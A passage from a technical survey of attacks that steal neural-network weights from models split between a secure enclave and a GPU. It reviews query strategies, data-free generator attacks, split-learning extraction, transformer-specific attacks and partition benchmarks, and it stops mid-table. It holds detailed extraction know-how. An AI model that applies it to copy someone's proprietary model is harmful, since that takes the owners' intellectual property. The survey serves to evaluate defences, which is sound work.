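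Most substitutes fall between these cases. A ReLU network with one input computes a series of connected straight pieces, and with enough pieces it can approximate a² closely. With ten equal pieces spread over [0, 1], the best mean squared error is about 0.0000006. If off-distribution probes cause the same ten pieces to be spread over [−10, 10], only one piece covers the real activations, and the other nine fit inputs that never occur. The error on that one piece is 0.09, which is 160,000 times higher.

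An attacker who uses such probes should therefore match the segment's architecture as closely as possible. This removes one source of error, but training may still fail to find the right weights, and a finite set of probes may not be enough to determine them.

### How thin is the activation manifold?

The activation manifold is the thin region of activation space where activations from real data concentrate. Researchers measure its dimension in two main ways, which can give very different results.

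Principal component analysis finds the perpendicular directions along which the data vary most. The usual measure of dimension is the number of these directions needed to account for some share of the variance, such as 90%. This counts the dimensions of the flat space that the data span, so a circle has two.

The intrinsic dimension is the number of coordinates needed to locate a point on the manifold. For a circle it is one, because an angle is enough. Ansuini, Laio and colleagues (2019), in *Intrinsic dimension of data representations in deep neural networks*, estimated it with a method called TwoNN. For each data point, the method divides the distance to the second-nearest neighbour by the distance to the nearest. If the data are about equally dense over that short distance, this ratio exceeds m with probability m^(−d), where d is the intrinsic dimension. In one dimension, half the points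 have a ratio above 2. In ten dimensions, half have a ratio above only 1.07. Given N ratios μ₁ to μ_N, the most likely dimension is

d = N / (ln μ₁ + … + ln μ_N).

The last hidden layer of VGG-16, an image classifier, has 4,096 neurons. About 200 principal components explained 90% of the variance in its activations, but TwoNN estimated their intrinsic dimension at only about 18. Earlier layers gave higher estimates. For images from single ImageNet categories, the estimate peaked at 100 to 120 in the VGG and ResNet families, roughly a fifth to two fifths of the way through the network.

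An estimate of 100 is decent evidence that activations cluster closely, but it isn't a reliable count of coordinates. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (Schulte and Rügamer, 2026) proves that the true intrinsic dimension can't rise from one layer to the next if each layer stretches distances by at most a fixed factor, which is true of almost all common layers. Yet the published estimates rise in the early layers. The estimators also fall further below the true dimension as it grows.

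Harley, Stinis and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Learned Representations of Neural Networks with Principal Component Analysis*, projected the activations of a ResNet-18 onto varying numbers of their leading principal components and trained simple classifiers on the result. The full network classified CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with 92.5% accuracy. From the fifth of its eight blocks onwards, the classifiers needed ten components or fewer to match that accuracy. In the first four blocks, two of the classifiers stopped improving after about 100 components, but a third, a support vector machine, kept improving until it had all of them. So an attacker can't safely ignore the directions in which real activations vary only slightly, at least in the first half of the network.

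Garg, Panda and Roy (2018), in *A Low Effort Approach to Structured CNN Design Using PCA*, counted principal components across a convolutional layer's filters, treating each position in each image as a separate data point. In one example, 11 components explained 99.9% of the variance across 64 filters. They used such counts to design smaller networks, which they trained from scratch. These networks had up to nine times fewer parameters and lost less than 1% in accuracy. A thief may therefore need only a substitute much smaller than the shielded segment, as long as it only has to handle real data.

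The principal components matter for a single linear layer, because the number of queries depends on how many flat dimensions the real activations span. For a segment with several layers, the intrinsic dimension indicates how hard it would be to cover the manifold with examples. Even a grid with two points per coordinate would need 262,144 points in 18 dimensions and about 10³⁰ in 100 dimensions. No attacker can cover the manifold this way, even with real data. The substitute therefore has to generalise from examples that are far apart, and it is more likely to do this well if those examples lie on the manifold.

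### Ways to choose the queries

In the thermometer model, real activations have the form (a, b, a + b) with a and b nearly equal. The table gives one query for each of six strategies.

| Strategy | Example | Needs write access? |
|---|---|---|
| Real data | (2, 1, 3) | No |
| Averaging two real activations | (1.5, 1.5, 3) | Not here, but usually in image networks |
| Slightly changing a real activation | (2.1, 1, 2.9) | Usually |
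| Noise with the mean and covariance of real activations | (2, 0.4, 2.4) | Not here, but usually in image networks |
| Unstructured noise | (−3, 7, 1) | Usually |
| Searching for disagreement between substitutes | (0, 0, 1) | Only if the search goes beyond the reachable set |

Averaging works well here because the thermometer's manifold is flat, so the average of two real activations is another real activation. If the manifold were curved, the average would lie off it. For example, two opposite points on a circle average to its centre, which is not on the circle.

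Small random changes mostly leave the manifold too. Using rendered images of 40 objects, Ansuini and colleagues estimated that activations after the fourth pooling layer of a VGG-16 network have an intrinsic dimension of about 19, in a space with 100,352 dimensions. On average, only about 0.02% of the squared length of a random change in that space lies along a 19-dimensional manifold. The attacker could instead move towards a similar real activation, which is again a form of averaging.

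Noise with the same mean and covariance as the real activations has the same variance in every direction, but it fills the flat space around the manifold. Ansuini and colleagues generated such noise for the last hidden layer of VGG-16 and estimated an intrinsic dimension about 100 times higher than for the real activations. They did not use the noise to train a substitute. The attacker needs real data to compute the mean and covariance and could send those data to the segment instead, so the noise is useful mainly when the real data run out.

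The attacker searches for disagreement by training two substitutes on the same queries and looking for an activation on which their outputs differ. This search takes no queries, because both substitutes run on the attacker's own machine. Suppose one substitute has the true neuron, max(0, h₁ − h₃ + 2), and the other has the earlier lookalike, max(0, 2 − h₂). An unrestricted search would soon find (0, 0, 1), where the two neurons output 1 and 2, and the attacker would use a query on a difference that never matters on real data. A search restricted to real activations would find no disagreement, so the attacker would not use that query.

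In the early 1990s, Eric Baum and Kenneth Lang had a neural network that was learning to read handwriting create its own images for a person to label. Many were hybrids that the person couldn't recognise as any character. An enclave without input checks, by contrast, returns an output for any tensor an attacker sends, though that output may have little relevance to real data.

### Training on noise alone

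Roberts, Prabhu and McAteer (2019), in *Model Weight Theft With Just Noise Inputs*, tested how well an attacker can copy a model without any real data. They trained four small image classifiers, sent each one 600,000 images of random black and white pixels, and trained a substitute on the class probabilities it returned. The substitute had the same architecture as the original, apart from layers used only in training.

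| What the images show | Original's accuracy | Substitute's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 99.0% | 95.9% |
| Handwritten Japanese characters (KMNIST) | 94.8% | 81.2% |
| Clothing (Fashion MNIST) | 92.2% | 75.3% |
| Letters in many typefaces (notMNIST) | 88.6% | 10.5% |

The last substitute did no better than guessing among ten classes, although it had the same architecture as the original. For clothing, the original classified only 12 of the 600,000 noise images as sneakers, so the substitute had few examples of that class. But uneven class sizes can't explain the failure on letters, where even the rarest class had 3,950 examples.

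The substitute's accuracy depended heavily on the kind of noise. In a shorter test on digits, with about 60,000 images, uniform noise gave 11.7% accuracy and independent black and white pixels gave 76.6%. Noise from the Ising model, a model of magnetism in which neighbouring pixels influence each other, gave 98.0%. Roberts and colleagues suggest that this noise worked better because neighbouring pixels in real images are also correlated. Activations at the boundary are correlated too, between neighbouring positions and between channels, so noise that reproduces these correlations would probably work better than independent numbers, although this is an inference from results on pixels.

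### Real images, related images and generated images

Truong and colleagues measured how the substitute's accuracy changes as the queries become less like the real data. Their target classified CIFAR-10 photographs with 95.5% accuracy. When they queried it with photographs from CIFAR-100, a related set with different classes, the substitute reached 93.5%. With pictures of house numbers, the best result was 66.6%, and with handwritten digits it was 37.2%. They also blended CIFAR-10 images with house numbers or digits in varying proportions, and accuracy fell as the share of the unrelated image rose.

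A target that read house numbers was much easier to copy. A substitute trained on completely random images reached over 84% accuracy, compared with 96.2% for the original. Truong and colleagues think this is because the task is simpler.

Both they and Kariyappa, Prakash and Qureshi (2020), in *MAZE*, developed attacks for a thief with no data at all. A third network, the generator, turns random numbers into images. The attacker alternates between training the substitute to match the target on these images and training the generator to make images on which the two disagree. The search is for disagreement with the target itself, so it does cost queries. To improve an image x, the attacker needs to know how the disagreement f changes with it, but can't compute this through a hidden model. The attacker therefore adds a small step ε in a random direction u, queries the target again and uses

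(f(x + εu) − f(x)) / ε

as an estimate of the slope in that direction. In the setting that Truong and colleagues chose, the generator took two of every seven queries.

Kariyappa and colleagues compared this attack with simpler ones. The table gives the accuracy of each substitute. For the related images, they used handwritten digits to copy the clothing classifier and photographs to copy the others.

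| Target's task | Original | Generator, no data | Related images | 100 real images, repeatedly altered | Uniform noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing | 91.0% | 82.9% | 47.3% | 62.7% | 37.6% |
| House numbers | 95.3% | 94.3% | 92.8% | 17.2% | 77.7% |
| Traffic signs | 97.4% | 88.3% | 89.9% | 12.8% | 18.6% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 92.3% | 89.9% | 82.6% | 25.1% | 10.0% |

The generator did best on three of the four tasks, but it used 30 million queries. The related images for CIFAR-10 came from the 50,000 images in the CIFAR-100 training set, so the generator used 600 times as many queries to gain seven percentage points. The attack with altered images also used few queries. If each of its six rounds of alteration doubled the set, it ended with 6,400 images, so its poor results may be due as much to the small number of queries as to the small perturbations.

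In a further test, Kariyappa and colleagues gave the generator 100 real training images and rewarded it for causing disagreement and for producing realistic images. The results are the clearest evidence that an attack needs fewer queries when those queries are closer to real data. To reach 90% of the original's accuracy, the attack on the traffic-sign classifier needed 1.25 million queries instead of 30 million. The attack needed 10 million instead of 30 million for CIFAR-10, and about half as many as before for house numbers. With the full budget, the substitutes reached 97 to 100% of the original's accuracy on all four tasks.

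Generator attacks are sensitive to the details of training. Truong and colleagues reached 88.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 20 million queries, but only 76.7% when they used Kariyappa and colleagues' measure of disagreement. Their best attempt to reproduce the whole MAZE attack on their own target reached 45.6%. None of these query counts includes the queries an attacker would need to find good settings.

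The form of the outputs mattered about as much. The target returned probabilities, from which Truong and colleagues reconstructed the raw scores. When they trained the substitute on the logarithms of the probabilities instead, its accuracy fell from 88.1% to 73.2%. An owner with read access gets the segment's raw outputs directly, regardless of who chose the inputs.

Another weakness is that the generator keeps changing what it produces. Nguyen, Le and Le-Khac (2025), in *Stabilizing Data-Free Model Extraction*, found that a substitute's accuracy goes up and down during such attacks, possibly for this reason. A thief with no real data can't tell which version of the substitute to keep, but the owner of a device can usually run real data through it and check which version works best. Nguyen and colleagues made accuracy steadier by training the generator to shift less. Kariyappa and colleagues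 had already found that retraining the substitute on old queries, which requires no new ones, improved its accuracy by 7.3% on average.

Some newer attacks use image generators that others trained on real pictures. *Explore the vulnerability of black-box models via diffusion models* (2025) describes using Stable Diffusion to make 200,000 images per dataset and sending each one to the target once. *DiMEx* (2026) searches among the images that a similar generator can produce, with a typical budget of under 100,000 queries. These attackers have no data from the target's training set, but their queries are much closer to real photographs than the noise Roberts and colleagues used. An attacker targeting a shielded middle segment could run such images through the exposed front layers without needing write access.

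### Evidence from split federated learning

In split learning, a client and a server train a network together, each holding some of its layers. *A Taxonomy of Attacks and Defenses in Split Learning* (Shabbir, Kanpak et al., 2025) describes a U-shaped version in which the client holds the first and last layers and the server holds the middle. This layout matches that of a shielded middle segment, with the server in place of the enclave. The client supplies the middle layers' input and receives their output as part of the protocol.

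*Model Extraction Attacks on Split Federated Learning* (Li, Rakin and colleagues, 2023) attacks a version of split learning in which many clients share the first layers and the server holds the rest. A client sends an activation and a label, and the server returns a gradient but no prediction. The gradient shows how a small change in each number of the activation would affect the server's error on that label.

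The target was VGG-11, an 11-layer classifier with 91.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The attacker knew the client's layers and the architecture of the server's layers. In the main test, the server's weights were fixed or nearly fixed, as they are in an enclave. The table shows how often the substitute and the original chose the same label.

| Attack | 2 hidden layers | 5 hidden layers | 8 hidden layers |
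|---|---|---|---|
| Optimise random images until the server's error is small, then train on them | 98.2% | 86.3% | 36.1% |
| Train a generator to make such images | 98.4% | 87.5% | 18.6% |
| Match the server's gradients on CIFAR-100 images | 99.9% | 84.3% | 12.6% |
| Train on 1,000 labelled CIFAR-10 images, with no queries | 99.3% | 94.8% | 71.8% |

The first three attacks had a budget of 100,000 gradient queries. All four attacks worked against two hidden layers. Against five or eight, the attacker did better with 1,000 real images and no queries. Using gradients to refine the labels of those images changed fidelity by less than one percentage point.

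Knowing the exposed layers helped far more. An attacker who trained a whole network from scratch on the same 1,000 images reached only 50.6% fidelity. Knowing the client's six layers, with the other five hidden, raised this to 94.8%. Any owner of a partitioned model has this advantage, even without reading or writing activations at the boundary.

Synthetic queries did worse on CIFAR-100, a harder task with 100 classes. With five hidden layers, fidelity was 16.7% for the optimised images and 7.1% for the generator. Even with two hidden layers, it was only 87.0% and 69.9%.

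These results don't measure the effect of write access. The synthetic queries were images that the attacker ran through the known client layers, so every activation was in the reachable set. Gradients also give the attacker limited information. When Li and colleagues let the attacker see predictions, the generator attack of Truong and colleagues copied five hidden layers with high accuracy, using 2 million queries. For this attack, hidden layers at the end of the network were much easier to copy than the whole network.

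Li and colleagues also tested substitutes with the wrong architecture, again with five hidden layers but only 10,000 gradient queries. They added or removed a layer, or doubled or halved the number of channels. Substitutes trained on real images had a fidelity of 93.9 to 94.8% with every architecture tested. With optimised random images, fidelity ranged from 74.7 to 81.0%, and the wider substitute did better than one with the correct architecture. Only gradient matching depended heavily on the right architecture, and any of the changes reduced its fidelity from 69.6% to under 19%. Hiding the segment's exact architecture would therefore do little to stop a thief who has real data.

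## What changes when the segment belongs to a transformer?

Transformers, the networks behind language models, take text as input, and text can't be changed in arbitrarily small steps. An owner who can only type prompts therefore can't move an activation by a small, chosen amount, as the attacks on ReLU networks require. Write access to the activations removes this limit, so in principle it is more useful here than in an image classifier. How much more depends on what the transformer does to a probe before it reaches any secret weights.

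### The path of one token

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a list of numbers, called an embedding, for each one. The list then passes through a stack of blocks, each of which computes corrections and adds them to it. This running total is called the residual stream. In the smallest GPT-2 model, it has 768 numbers per token.

A transformer block corrects each token's list twice. Attention first brings in information from earlier tokens, and then the feed-forward network, two linear layers with an activation function between them, processes each token separately. A normalisation step usually rescales the list before each correction. If the enclave holds a run of whole blocks, a query is a sequence of lists, one per token.

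The residual additions help the owner attack the enclave. If the enclave holds a single feed-forward block and returns x + g(x), the owner knows x and can subtract it to get g(x). In a stack of ReLU layers without skip connections, which Canales-Martínez and colleagues assumed, inactive neurons permanently block changes in some directions. In a transformer, a change to the residual stream also travels around each block. The owner can therefore probably still move the input of later blocks in nearly every direction, although the hidden blocks add corrections that the owner can't yet predict.

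### Text reaches only isolated points

GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so the first token's activation at any boundary can take at most 50,257 values. Two tokens allow about 2.5 billion combinations. The number grows quickly with the length of the text, but the possible activations remain separate points, and the owner can't choose where they lie. To measure a slope, the owner needs two activations that are very close together and differ in a known direction, and is unlikely to get such a pair from text.

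Methods that don't measure slopes are much less affected. Recovering a linear layer with 768 inputs takes 769 affinely independent activations, however far apart they are, and one-token prompts alone provide 65 times that many candidates.

The owner can also get continuous changes by writing at a point before the boundary. If the embedding layer runs on the GPU, the owner can overwrite its output and let the exposed front layers process the result. Image transformers take pixels, which vary almost continuously, so for them the difference between supplying ordinary inputs and overwriting activations is much smaller.

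### An attack that needed close activations

Li and colleagues ran into this limit in their study of shuffled activations. They attacked a form of secure inference that gives the client the intermediate activations so it can compute the nonlinear steps quickly, without encryption. To protect the weights, the server shuffles the entries of each activation differently for every query.

The client can match up the entries only if two activations are nearly identical, so that an entry of 0.73100 in one list almost certainly corresponds to 0.73101 in the other. Two different prompts give values too far apart for this, and the client can't change a token by a small amount. Li and colleagues point out that the attack would be trivial if the client submitted slightly altered activations, but their client follows the protocol. It sends the same prompt repeatedly, and random rounding errors in the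 protocol, each about four millionths, make the activations differ slightly.

The attack correctly matched more than 97% of the entries in the tested layers of Pythia-70m and GPT-2, two small language models. The client could then solve a linear system for the weights. The 32,768 queries mentioned earlier were for Pythia, and GPT-2 took just under 50,000. The estimated cost was under a dollar, but this is based on ordinary commercial API prices and leaves out the extra cost of secure inference.

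The weight errors, mostly 0.01 or less, still added up. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better:

| | Pythia-70m | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 31.81 | 21.11 |
| Copy | 44.46 | 47.92 |
| Copy after at most 6 minutes of further training | 32.43 | 21.15 |

This is good evidence of what a client can do by reading activations without writing them. However, the client read the activations at every linear layer, so one query supplied equations for all the layers, and the number of queries depended on the widest layer rather than the depth. The owner of a shielded segment sees only the activations entering and leaving it. But a plain partition doesn't shuffle anything, so its owner can use varied text instead of nearly identical activations.

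### What normalisation leaves of a probe

LayerNorm, the version in GPT-2, subtracts the average of the list from every entry and divides by the standard deviation. RMSNorm, common in newer models, only divides by the root-mean-square size. Both add a small constant, often 0.00001, under the square root to avoid dividing by zero. With that constant, and leaving out the learned scale factors that follow, four activations come out like this:

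| Activation | After LayerNorm | After RMSNorm |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 3, 3) | (−1.41, 0.71, 0.71) | (0, 1.22, 1.22) |
| (0, 30, 30) | (−1.41, 0.71, 0.71) | (0, 1.22, 1.22) |
| (5, 8, 8) | (−1.41, 0.71, 0.71) | (0.70, 1.12, 1.12) |
| (0, 0.003, 0.003) | (−0.58, 0.29, 0.29) | (0, 0.75, 0.75) |

Making a probe ten times larger has no effect, so the owner can't use large entries to force a neuron on. With LayerNorm, adding the same number to every entry has no effect either. The owner can still choose the probe's direction freely. If the probe's entries already have an average of zero and a standard deviation of one, LayerNorm passes them on almost unchanged.

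The last row shows a way around the loss of scale. When the activation is tiny, the constant added during normalisation dominates and the output shrinks. An owner who can write activations could therefore send shorter probes through the normalisation, provided the boundary has enough numerical precision. Text would almost never produce activations that small.

Normalisation also makes some weights impossible to determine. Only the product of the learned scale factors and the next layer's weights affects the output. After LayerNorm the entries add up to zero, so the owner can't detect a constant added to all of a neuron's effective weights. A copy works equally well with any of these equivalent weights.

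### Attention with one token and with more

Attention uses four matrices. The query matrix Q multiplies the current token's list, and the key matrix K multiplies the list of each token that the current token can attend to, including itself. The dot product of the query result and each key result is a score. The softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1. The output is the weighted average of the tokens' lists, multiplied by the value matrix V and then the output matrix O.

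With a single token, the attention weight must be 1, so attention just multiplies the list by OV. The owner is then dealing with an ordinary linear layer, and one-token prompts, natural or crafted, are enough to find OV.

An attacker can use two-token queries to find the difference between two tokens' attention scores. In *Provably Learning Attention with Queries*, Bhattamishra, Shah and colleagues (2026) study attention that returns a single number, so a vector v takes the place of OV. Suppose the one-token queries (1, 0) and (0, 1) return 4 and 1, which means v = (4, 1). The attacker then sends the sequence (1, 1), (0, 1), whose tokens would return 5 and 1 on their own. If the output is 4, the first token's weight must be 0.75, and the two scores differ by ln(0.75/0.25), or about 1.1. This difference is one entry of the matrix W = KᵀQ. When each token is a list of d numbers, recovering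 v and W takes d + d² queries.

The count doesn't depend on the crafted tokens, which just simplify the algebra. Any two known activations x₁ and x₂ whose one-token outputs differ give the equation (x₁ − x₂)ᵀWx₂ = ln(α/(1 − α)), where α is the first token's weight. The equation is linear in W, so enough varied two-token texts should also determine W. As with a single linear layer, an owner who can read the output gains little from writing activations.

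Attackers can never determine Q and K separately, because any invertible change of basis in K can be undone in Q. For example, doubling K and halving Q leaves every attention score the same. The same holds for V and O. Attackers need only the product of each pair, which has low rank because each attention head has far fewer dimensions than the residual stream. With a width of 4,096 and a head size of 128, W has about 1 million degrees of freedom instead of 16.8 million, and Bhattamishra and colleagues prove that the number of queries can fall roughly in proportion.

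Real models add up the outputs of many heads, which makes recovery harder. If two heads have the same W, no query can separate their value vectors. *Provably Learning Multi-Head Attention with Queries* (Kim and Kim, 2026) merges such heads and recovers the rest. The attacker sends one unusual token with m copies of another. Each head gives the unusual token a weight of r/(m + r), where r differs between heads, so the attacker can separate the heads' contributions by varying m.

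For H heads, the method takes 4Hd² − 2H + 1 queries, or about 28 million at GPT-2's size. The theorem assumes exact arithmetic. It also assumes that each query returns one output number, so an owner who reads all 768 might need fewer queries. The method depends on write access, because repeated words generally have different activations by the time they reach a middle layer. It also leaves out the rotation by position that many recent models apply to attention queries and keys.

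Experiments on attention heads are less advanced. When the protocol also hid the results of Q, K and V, Li and colleagues recovered the combined value and output weights, with errors below 0.004 for Pythia and 0.14 for GPT-2. They left the query-key product to future work because recovering it for GPT-2 requires solving for 589,824 (768²) unknowns at once.

### Feed-forward blocks without kinks

Many feed-forward blocks use GELU or SiLU, smooth curves that resemble a ReLU with a rounded corner. Their slope never jumps, so attacks that search for kinks won't find any, but an attacker can measure curvature instead.

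Suppose a hidden neuron has weights (1, 2). Its contribution to the output's second derivatives is a multiple of the matrix with rows (1, 2) and (2, 4). An attacker can tell from this matrix that the second weight is twice the first, though (−1, −2) would give the same matrix. With many neurons, each output's second derivatives are a different combination of the same matrices, and the attacker searches for one set of neurons that fits all the combinations.

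Hasan and Vassilev (2026) tested this in *Curvature Cryptanalysis of Smooth Transformer Feed-Forward Networks*, using small image transformers with 64 numbers per token and 128 hidden neurons. They sent 8,193 crafted activations, all close to one random point, directly into the feed-forward branch. The recovered weight directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.9 with the true ones in 87% of cases for GELU and 91% for SiLU. They then kept those directions fixed and fitted everything else on 12,000 natural activations. With the copied branch in place, the classifiers gave the same label as the originals on 93% of test images for GELU and 95% for SiLU.

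These figures don't show that the crafted queries improved fidelity. The natural queries returned 768,000 numbers for a branch with 16,576 parameters, so they might have been enough on their own. Hasan and Vassilev didn't test this by training a substitute on the natural queries alone, without the recovered directions.

The experiment does show that being able to choose the distance between probes is useful. Rounding outputs to four decimal places reduced average similarity from about 0.92 to 0.33, and making the steps between probes 30 times longer restored it. An owner who can only type text cannot choose this distance. But Hasan and Vassilev sent their probes in after the normalisation step. Probes sent in at a boundary between whole blocks would pass through that step, which adds curvature of its own.

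Many recent language models use a gated feed-forward block, in which each hidden neuron multiplies one linear function, passed through an activation function, by a second linear function. In *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Isolated Bias-Free GLU Feed-Forward Blocks by Antipodal Separation*, Shi and Fu (2026) combine curvature with pairs of opposite activations, x and −x. SiLU and GELU both satisfy f(z) − f(−z) = z, so adding the block's responses to x and −x removes the curved part of the activation function. This leaves products of the two linear functions, which help to determine the signs.

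On three layers of Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model, the full attack took about 28.5 million queries per layer and recovered the weights behind 128 of the 1,024 outputs. The copies' median error was below one part in a million. Counting equations gives a minimum of about 52,000 queries for the same weights, so the attack used more than 500 times that many. These targets also computed in 64-bit precision. In four tests with less precise arithmetic, on various models, the median error was between 0.3% and 4.6%, and none of the copies reproduced every stored weight.

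### Who can send hidden states into a model?

Ordinary language-model APIs accept text, and Shi and Fu describe recovering a single block's responses from the model's final outputs as an unsolved problem. Hasan and Vassilev suggest that direct access could arise in modular or split-inference systems but don't name a product. U-shaped split learning, however, is designed to accept activations from the client.

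On devices, language models are usually split by type of operation rather than into a shielded run of blocks. Recent systems keep normalisation and activation functions in the enclave and send the large matrix multiplications, with disguised weights, to the GPU, according to *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026). The attacker in that paper records every tensor that crosses the boundary but follows the protocol, so it never sends a crafted activation. Saini and colleagues did draw activations from a normal distribution in one simulation, but to test tampering with results.

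Nobody appears to have compared crafted with natural activations on the same shielded transformer block. A fair test would give two attackers the same access to the block's outputs and the same number of queries, let only one of them submit crafted activations, and score each attacker's copy of the block on new text. The attacker limited to natural activations would be a strong competitor, because text is plentiful and the exposed front layers turn it into realistic activations without using any queries.

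## What have attacks on TEE-partitioned models tested?

Published attacks on partitioned models have mostly tested whether exposed weights help an attacker steal the model when the attacker sends ordinary images and sees only the predicted labels. Several papers warn that an attacker could also record or change the tensors that enter and leave the enclave, but they don't test this. None of the evaluations below compares natural with crafted activations on the same shielded layers.

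### A benchmark of five partition schemes

The usual reference point is the benchmark that Zhang and colleagues released in 2023 and presented at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2024. They reviewed 15 systems for splitting a model between an enclave and a GPU, sorted ten of them into five types and attacked one system of each type:

- DarkneTZ shields the deepest layers, which in this test meant only the last one.
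- Serdab shields the first four layers.
- Magnitude shields the ReLUs and the 1% of weights with the largest absolute values.
- SOTER shields a random 20% of the layers and multiplies the others by a secret number.
- ShadowNet shields the ReLUs and disguises the convolutions, which run on the GPU.

Each victim model started as a public, pre-trained model that its owner trained further on private data. The attacker downloads the same public model and copies the exposed layers from the device into it, so only the shielded layers still have their public weights. ShadowNet disguises the exposed layers, so the attacker first uses the public model to undo the disguise. The attacker then sends images to the device, records the labels it returns, and trains the substitute model on them, following a standard attack called Knockoff Nets. The attack uses fewer images than 1% of the victim's training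 set.

The main results cover three image classifiers (AlexNet, ResNet-18 and VGG-16) and four datasets (CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, STL10 and the face photographs in UTKFace). The table gives the substitute's accuracy for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100. The last column gives accuracy as a multiple of the attacker's accuracy against a fully shielded model, averaged over all 12 combinations.

| What the enclave protects | ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 | Average multiple |
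|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 81.63% | 4.28 |
| Random 20% of layers (SOTER) | 79.28% | 3.76 |
| ReLUs, with disguised convolutions outside (ShadowNet) | 78.51% | 4.28 |
| First four layers (Serdab) | 78.01% | 4.03 |
| ReLUs and largest 1% of weights (Magnitude) | 74.84% | 3.91 |
| Last layer (DarkneTZ) | 70.11% | 3.92 |
| Private add-on layers (TEESlice, the researchers' own design) | 10.90% | 1.23 |
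| Whole model | 15.41% | 1.00 |

SOTER is the closest of these to a shielded middle segment. On average, it protected the model best among the five existing systems, but the attacker still did almost four times as well as it did against a fully shielded model.

The multiples depend heavily on how well the attacker does against the fully shielded model. On UTKFace, the attacker reached 45 to 49% against that model, so no scheme's multiple could be much above 2. For VGG-16 on CIFAR-100, the attacker reached only 10.93%, and leaving the model unprotected gave a multiple of 6.7.

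The individual results behind SOTER's average also vary widely. On STL10, the substitute for VGG-16 reached 89.46% accuracy, almost the same as the original's 90.03%, while the substitute for AlexNet reached 37.60%, about half the original's 76.55%. Shielding some middle layers can therefore make this attack much less effective, though not reliably.

### Why the exposed weights decide the result

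The attacker has the same public model and the same query limit whether the enclave holds some or all of the layers. The difference between 15.41% and 79.28% therefore comes from the exposed weights.

The queries return very little information. The attacker sends fewer than 500, which is less than 1% of CIFAR-100's 50,000 training images and fewer than five per class. Each label names one of 100 classes, so it carries at most log₂ 100 bits, or about 6.6. Even 500 labels would carry at most about 3,300 bits, enough to store about 104 of ResNet-18's more than 11 million weights at 32-bit precision.

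Crafted activations would not raise this limit, because each would still return a single label. They might produce more useful labels for training but couldn't supply enough equations to solve for a layer. The benchmark's query limit and label-only output therefore rule out the algebraic attacks on linear and ReLU layers.

Public pre-trained weights can give an attacker much of the missing information about the shielded layers. If the owner's further training changed those layers only slightly, the public versions are already close to the originals, and a few hundred labels may be enough to adjust them. Zhang and colleagues could recover 95% of the disguised weights in ShadowNet by comparing them with the public model from which the private one was trained. According to Zhou and colleagues, two later attacks, ArrowMatch and one from the paper on a defence called LoRO, also rely on the similarity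 between disguised weights and a public model.

The benchmark's attacker neither records nor writes activations at the boundary. The average multiple of 3.76 for SOTER is good evidence that exposing most of a fine-tuned model is dangerous, but it provides almost no evidence about crafted activations.

The same limitation affects the benchmark's estimates of how much to shield. Zhang and colleagues looked for the smallest protected share that would make the attack no more effective than it is against a fully shielded model. When they shielded AlexNet from its last layer backwards, 39.44% of the computation was enough on STL10 and UTKFace, but on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 the enclave had to hold the whole network. Relying on the 39.44% figure means assuming that the attacker learns only from labels.

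### Training on what crosses the boundary

In the extended *TEESlice* paper of November 2024, Li and colleagues consider an attacker who records the enclave's inputs and outputs. If the enclave holds a single convolution and protects neither tensor, the attacker can use the recorded pairs to solve linear equations for the weights. If it holds several layers, including non-linear ones, the attacker can use the pairs as extra supervision when training a substitute model.

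One way to do this is to minimise

L(θ) = Σᵢ ℓ(ŷᵢ(θ), yᵢ) + λ Σᵢ ‖S_θ(hᵢ) − F(hᵢ)‖²

where F and S_θ are again the segment and its substitute, and hᵢ is the activation that image i produces at the boundary. The first term penalises the attacker's copy of the whole model when its prediction ŷᵢ differs from the recorded label yᵢ. The second term compares the outputs of the segment and its substitute directly, and λ sets how much this comparison counts.

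The second term can carry far more information than the first. Suppose a shielded segment of ResNet-18 consists of two 3×3 convolutions with 256 channels, each followed by a ReLU, and returns a 14 × 14 map. Each photograph then gives the attacker 50,176 numbers besides the label, so 500 photographs give about 25 million numbers for a segment with about 1.2 million weights. Many of those numbers would be zero or nearly repeat one another, so 500 photographs may not be enough. But reading the activations at the segment's boundary might allow a close copy with a query budget similar to the benchmark's, in which case crafted activations would save few queries.

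Li and colleagues also describe an attacker who slightly changes the GPU's result before it enters the enclave, observes how the enclave's output changes, and gradually infers what is inside. Attacks on whole ReLU networks use the same slope measurement. The paper doesn't test this attack or estimate how many queries it would take. Its experiments extend the earlier benchmark, again with labels only and with fewer queries than 1% of the training set size. Substitute models built against existing partition schemes were 3.85 to 4.56 times as accurate as those built against a fully shielded model, compared with 4.57 times when nothing was shielded.

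Mao and colleagues also point out that an attacker who sees the outputs of an activation function may be able to infer its inputs and then solve for the weights of the preceding linear layer. *TBNet* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) presents DarkneTZ as vulnerable to an attacker who watches the feature maps that enter and leave the shielded layers, then trains substitute layers to behave similarly. The paper gives no measurements of this attack.

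Many designs leave the tensors that cross the boundary readable. The survey in the extended *TEESlice* paper lists seven systems that split a network at a single point. Only one of them, Shredder, adds noise to the tensor that crosses, and it does so to protect users' data from a cloud server.

In *MirrorNet*, Liu, Luo and colleagues (2023) also warn that two-way traffic helps an attacker infer what the enclave computes. To test a related weakness, they trained LeNet-5, a small image classifier, on CIFAR-10, then replaced its final dense layer with a randomly initialised layer. With the convolutions frozen, 20 training passes over 1% of the data restored the original accuracy.

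This shows that hiding only the last layer gives little protection. In the standard LeNet-5, that layer has 850 parameters, and 1% of CIFAR-10's training set is 500 images. The attacker retrained the layer on the dataset itself, so the result doesn't depend on reading or writing at the boundary. It is also weak evidence about a middle segment, where a substitute has to produce activations that the later layers can use.

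### Evaluations since 2025

Newer evaluations mostly keep the attack that Zhang and colleagues used and change the defence. *MirageNet* (Zheng, Li and Ding, 2026) extends the range of query budgets, while Saini and colleagues let the attacker directly control what enters the enclave. The table compares these evaluations with the 2023 benchmark.

| Evaluation | What the attacker can read | What the attacker writes | Query budget | Output used | Aim |
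|---|---|---|---|---|---|
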